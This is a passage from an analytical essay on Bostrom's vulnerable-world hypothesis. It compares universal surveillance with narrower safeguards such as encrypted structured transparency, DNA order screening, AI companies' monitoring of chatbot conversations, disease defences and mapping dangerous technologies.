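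But 15 per cent is only the minimum, and some of the catastrophes the system prevented might have killed everyone. Suppose that extinction and permanent tyranny are equally bad, and each is 100 times as bad as a catastrophe from which humanity recovers. With the original percentages, the system would be worth having only if more than about six in ten of the catastrophes it prevented would have killed everyone. Someone who thinks life under a tyrant is much better than no life at all would accept a smaller share. If extinction were twice as bad as permanent tyranny, three in ten would be enough.

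## Could narrower measures do the job?

The choice between risking devastation and risking tyranny would be easier if something less intrusive than the High-tech Panopticon could prevent the same catastrophes. Governments could keep the cameras but hide nearly everything they record, or monitor only the few businesses a plotter might need, such as companies that make DNA. They could also make attacks less deadly, or reduce the number of people with a reason to attempt them, without monitoring individuals.

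| Measure | What it observes | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech Panopticon | Everything people say and do | Preparations that a camera can recognise | Preparations that look innocent or are over too quickly |
| The same cameras with encrypted recordings | Just as much, but officers see only alarms | The same | The same, plus any plotter who gains from delays |
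| Screening of DNA orders | Orders and customers | People who order dangerous DNA from a company that checks | Other suppliers, and weapons that need no DNA |
| Monitoring by AI companies | Conversations with their models | People who reveal a plan to a chatbot | People who say nothing, or who run a model themselves |
| Vaccines, air filters and outbreak detection | Diseases | Nobody, but they reduce deaths | Bombs, and diseases that outrun the defences |
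| A map of dangerous technologies | Research | Dangerous inventions that experts can foresee | Inventions that nobody foresees |

### Recording everything and revealing almost nothing

As a safeguard, Bostrom suggested structured transparency, which means designing an information system so that each party learns only what it legitimately needs and nobody can operate it alone. He thought that with clever cryptography there might be "no fundamental barrier" to a surveillance system that did its official job well and was fairly hard to misuse. He left open how likely anyone was to build such a system.

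*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) sets out what such systems need. One of its examples is the bomb-sniffing dog, which lets the police know whether a suitcase is safe without showing them the clothes and letters inside. Video is much worse in this respect, because an officer cannot find out whether a man is building a weapon in his kitchen without also seeing his family and whatever is on the table. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem.

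The first step towards solving it is to calculate with data that nobody can read. Suppose the software gives a woman a suspicion score of 7 for buying a centrifuge. Her tag could split the 7 into three random-looking numbers, 34, 81 and 92, which add up to 207, or 7 if everyone ignores the hundreds. It sends a court, a privacy regulator and a monitoring station one number each. If any two of them combine their numbers, they learn nothing about the score, because the missing number could make it anything from 0 to 99.

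The institutions can still add up scores without seeing them. If she later scores 5 for a remark, the tag might split it into 60, 12 and 33. Each institution adds its two numbers, again ignoring hundreds, and gets 94, 93 and 25. These add up to 212, which gives her total of 12 when the hundreds are ignored. With more steps, the institutions could hide even the total and work out only whether it passed a threshold. Because a video is also a set of numbers, they could in principle analyse the whole recording this way.

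It would be expensive, because recognising an object takes vastly more steps than adding two scores, and the institutions have to exchange messages throughout. Another method, homomorphic encryption, lets one computer work on data it can't decrypt, but it needs much more computation. If encryption made the analysis a thousand times more expensive, the list price of watching one person for a year would rise from about $3,700 to $3.7 million. That would delay an affordable system by three years if prices fell tenfold each year, or by ten years if they halved each year.

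Analysing the video on the tag and sending out only an alarm would be cheaper. But the detector would then be inside the tag, and a plotter could take his apart to learn what sets it off.

The second step is to release only a single flag, "investigate" or "don't". The system also has to restrict the questions officials can ask, because a series of answers can reveal a great deal even if each one reveals little. Thirty-three well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to single out any one of eight billion people, so an official who could ask anything would hardly need to see the video.

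Differential privacy, a standard way to protect people in published statistics, can't help here. It keeps a result nearly the same whether or not any one person's data is included. That works for a health ministry counting flu cases, but an alarm about a lone plotter has to depend on that person's data.

The third step is to require several independent parties to consent. Suppose five institutions each hold part of a key, and each has a 10 per cent chance of coming under the control of someone who would abuse it. If all five must agree and they fail independently, the chance of abuse is 1 in 100,000. But if each institution answered an alarm in time in 99.9 per cent of cases, all five would do so in only 99.5 per cent, and about 40 of 8,000 plotters would get through. Letting any three of the five approve an alarm would almost eliminate these misses, but would raise the chance of abuse to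 nearly 1 in 100.

It would be better to treat alarms and rules differently. An alarm that fits the approved definition of a catastrophe could go to an officer automatically, while changing the definition would require all five signatures. Legislators rarely need to change the definition within four minutes, although they might have only days after a new weapon is discovered.

The last step is an audit. Tags can sign their recordings digitally, which stops a plotter from sending in someone else's, though he could still point his camera at a screen. Auditors can check that the computers ran the approved program, and test the results for signs of abuse, without seeing any recordings. Ordinary inspectors have to look at the data they are protecting, so each inspector is another person who could misuse it. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem, which they think encrypted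 audits can solve.

A system built this way would stop an officer from watching his neighbours and a single minister from searching for critics. It would do much less against a government that controlled every key-holder. If one president appointed the heads of all five institutions, the institutions would not fail independently, and the chance of abuse would be closer to the chance of a bad president than to 1 in 100,000.

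Encryption also protects people only from uses that the rules forbid. If a legislature added strikes to the list of catastrophes and every key-holder approved the change, the system would identify the strikers while keeping their other activities private. Trask and colleagues concede the general point and give the example of someone who uses perfectly encrypted data to manipulate the people it came from.

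Hiding the recordings of people who are not flagged would not make false alarms less common. Even if the system wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent of the world's population each year, officers would have to open the files of 800,000 innocent people to clear them.

Nielsen hopes for a more ambitious system, "provably beneficial surveillance", that would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as those people have today. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where they apply and practical safeguards elsewhere. He is encouraged that people have explored such designs so little. Most surveillance systems have served the regime first, with little outside oversight or competition, and have rarely divided the work among parties with different motives. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most East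 Germans, yet such companies seem to have done individuals surprisingly little harm.

Apple's customers can buy a different phone, however, and Apple can't arrest them. People under a worldwide system would have neither protection. Engineers might prove that a program ran unaltered and released only one flag. The hardest question is whether it flags only people who intend mass murder, and engineers can't prove that, because nobody has a mathematical definition of that intention.

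### Checking DNA orders

Companies make DNA to order, and someone trying to engineer a disease might need to buy some. A company that screens its orders compares each one with a list of dangerous sequences and checks that the customer is a real person or institution with a legitimate use for the DNA. This screening would affect the student of epidemics only when she ordered DNA and would probably never affect the novelist, and it wouldn't involve filming either of them.

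Structured transparency is already practical for screening DNA orders, because comparing sequences takes far less computing than understanding video. SecureDNA, a free screening system, checks orders in encrypted form, so it doesn't learn what customers are making and they don't see the list of hazards.

Tests have found gaps in screening. MIT researchers reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had filled test orders for disguised pieces of a dangerous virus. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign harmful proteins on a computer, and screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Screening is a useful barrier, but missing 3 per cent is a large gap if one success could be catastrophic.

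At the start of 2026, neither the United States, Britain nor the European Union had a law in force that made every DNA company screen its orders:

- **United States:** A White House framework of 2024 told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar proposed a compulsory rule for the whole industry in early 2026.
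- **Britain:** The government published guidance for companies and their customers in October 2024, but following it was voluntary.
- **European Union:** The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025, as part of a Biotech Act that needed the approval of the European Parliament and member states.

Voluntary screening protects people less than its share of the market suggests. If companies with 80 per cent of sales check their orders, a plotter can still buy from one of the others, or use a machine to make DNA in his own laboratory. Bostrom suggests that governments should restrict who can buy such machines and leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. He would also consider licences for amateur biologists, better tracking of important equipment, and background checks on staff in some laboratories.

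Background checks would be most useful soon after a dangerous discovery. For the first few years, a new weapon might require specialist skills and equipment found in only one type of laboratory. Governments could then check a few thousand people instead of watching eight billion, and use the time to prepare for the weapon becoming easy to make.

### What AI companies tell the police

A plotter who lacks expertise may ask an AI model for help, and the company that runs the model can read the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how software scans ChatGPT conversations for signs of violence or other forbidden uses, and how trained staff review what it flags. They can dismiss the case, refer it for deeper investigation or close the account. The company tells the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

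A mass shooting in Canada showed how much depends on that threshold. On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company's software had detected the shooter's account in June 2025, and that staff had reviewed and closed it. They didn't tell the police, because they saw no sign of credible and imminent planning. The shooter had also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

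By the time of the letter, OpenAI had changed its criteria so that staff could report a user even if the user hadn't mentioned a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules the company would have reported the account it closed in June. The police would have had about eight months' notice. Nobody can know whether they would have prevented the shooting, since they might have found no grounds to do more than talk to the shooter.

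Looser criteria lead to more reports, including some about people who would never have hurt anyone. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown of those cases by country, type of threat or outcome. Even if ChatGPT had only 500 million users, 200 referrals a quarter would be fewer than two a year per million users. Outsiders can't tell from this seemingly low rate whether the threshold is too high or too low, because they don't know how many reports were mistaken.

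One of OpenAI's reports led to the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, Rijo reports.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the cases that OpenAI doesn't report. When British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but it will choose what to include. An independent auditor with access to a sample of dismissed cases would be a better check.

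Much of what the police learn from OpenAI now depends on the company's own decisions. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, fewer than the referrals the company volunteered in the following three months. Milder responses than referral are also possible. ChatGPT will be able to end conversations with people who seem fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause their accounts, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A Canadian bill would establish crisis protocols for conversations about violence, self-harm or suicide, The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reported in June.

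Unlike a panopticon limited to catastrophes, monitoring of chatbot conversations covers only part of a person's life and looks for threats of every size. It can bring a man who threatens one neighbour to the attention of the police, but it will miss a man who plans to kill a billion people if he never mentions the plan to a chatbot.

A plotter can also download a model and run it on his own computers, where no company sees what he asks. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available models. If the same gap applied to weapons, a company that carefully monitored a dangerous new ability would have about three months before people could use something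 similar unobserved. The scores measure general ability, so the gap for biology could be longer or shorter. The largest models need expensive hardware, and the firms that rent it out could check their customers, but a plotter with enough money could buy his own.

### Making an attack less deadly

Defences against disease work even if nobody finds the plotter. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If cleaner indoor air halved transmission and masks halved it again, each infected person would infect only 0.75 others on average, and the outbreak would shrink. Filters remove germs whether or not anyone has identified them, so they could help against an airborne disease that nobody had foreseen.

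Earlier detection makes every other response easier. Laboratories can test sewage for signs of disease. Because a sample combines waste from thousands of people, it can reveal an outbreak without identifying a patient. If cases double every week, finding the outbreak three weeks earlier means facing one-eighth as many cases.

Vaccines take longer. Scientists published the Covid-19 virus's genome 326 days before Britain authorised the first vaccine to complete large trials. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a target of 100 days. If cases doubled weekly, one case would become about 16,000 in that time, and vaccinating billions of people would take longer. Governments would therefore need filters, masks and other ways to slow the disease while they waited.

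These defences also allow other measures to be less reliable. If defences cut the deaths from each release of a disease from 100 million to one million, devastating civilization would take 1,200 releases instead of 12. Suppose that controls on DNA and AI also kept all but 80 of the 8,000 people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual from obtaining the disease. If all 80 released it, 80 million people would die. That is about as many as in the Second World War, but it is 1 per cent of humanity and far below Bostrom's threshold. The controls in this example stop 99 per cent of plotters, whereas the panopticon might need to stop 99.99 per cent or more if one success were enough to devastate civilization.

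The example works only if the defences and controls don't fail together. A plotter who found a disease that vaccines couldn't stop, and a way to make it without ordering DNA, would defeat both. Defences against disease also don't protect against bombs.

### Mapping the urn

Ćirković thinks Bostrom gives up too soon on steering which technologies get invented. He would identify the technologies Bostrom calls "black balls" before anyone invents them, and leave them uninvented. He proposes a map of possible technologies, showing which ones depend on which, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. A government with such a map could restrict one dangerous branch of research and leave the rest alone.

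He compares the task to repairing a car. Someone who knows nothing about engines would think it hopeless to find one faulty part among thousands, but a mechanic can do it with a rough idea of what the main groups of parts do. Forecasters already have some of the tools for drawing a map, including expert surveys, patent studies, and mathematical methods for combining uncertain judgements.

But a mechanic works on a machine that somebody has already designed. The people on Nielsen's planet of magnesium sand could not have put fire on their map before they understood the chemistry. Ćirković answers such doubts by pointing out that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Orville Wright said that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković leaves it to the sceptic to prove that a map can't be made. His argument is a good reason to start drawing one, but a government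 that relied on the map instead of surveillance would need evidence that it omitted nothing important.

A detailed map could also help the people it was meant to stop. Nielsen compares some weapons to the demons in folk tales that people summon by saying their true names, because knowing what to look for may be most of the work of finding such a weapon. The map-makers would have to keep the most dangerous parts secret, perhaps by giving each research funder a simple warning about its own projects instead of a copy of the map.

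Ćirković would also reduce the number of would-be attackers by countering totalitarian movements. He argues that the membership of the apocalyptic residual changes, so researchers should ask which experiences make someone want to destroy civilization. He suggests that people who turned against the world because of a cruel regime may be easier to win back, since their opposition probably began with a moral judgement, though he presents this as an intuition that needs more research. Resisting totalitarian movements doesn't require anyone to wear a camera, and it would be worth doing even if winning these people back prevented few catastrophes.

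### When everyone would still have to be watched

Bostrom says it might be prudent to begin with narrower measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely to appear, and he names disease monitoring and air filtration among the technologies to promote. But he argues that such measures protect against only some scenarios and may stop working. The three-month lead of the best AI models over downloadable ones, for example, gives only temporary protection. DNA screening could also stop working if machines for making DNA became cheap and common.

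Universal surveillance would be the only measure that could work if the materials were too common for their sale to be controlled, the preparations were too quick and too hard to see for ordinary police work, and no defence could keep the damage below the level of a catastrophe. Easy nukes would meet all three conditions, since glass, metal and batteries are everywhere, one person could assemble the bomb at home, and no defence would protect a city from the explosion. An engineered disease might meet none of them if making it took months and special supplies, and if filters and vaccines worked against it.

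The second condition also limits what the panopticon could achieve. The preparations have to escape the notice of shopkeepers, neighbours and detectives but be visible to a camera around the plotter's neck, and they have to take longer than an officer needs to reach him. A bomb that takes an afternoon to assemble from household goods would meet these requirements, but one that takes ten seconds would not.
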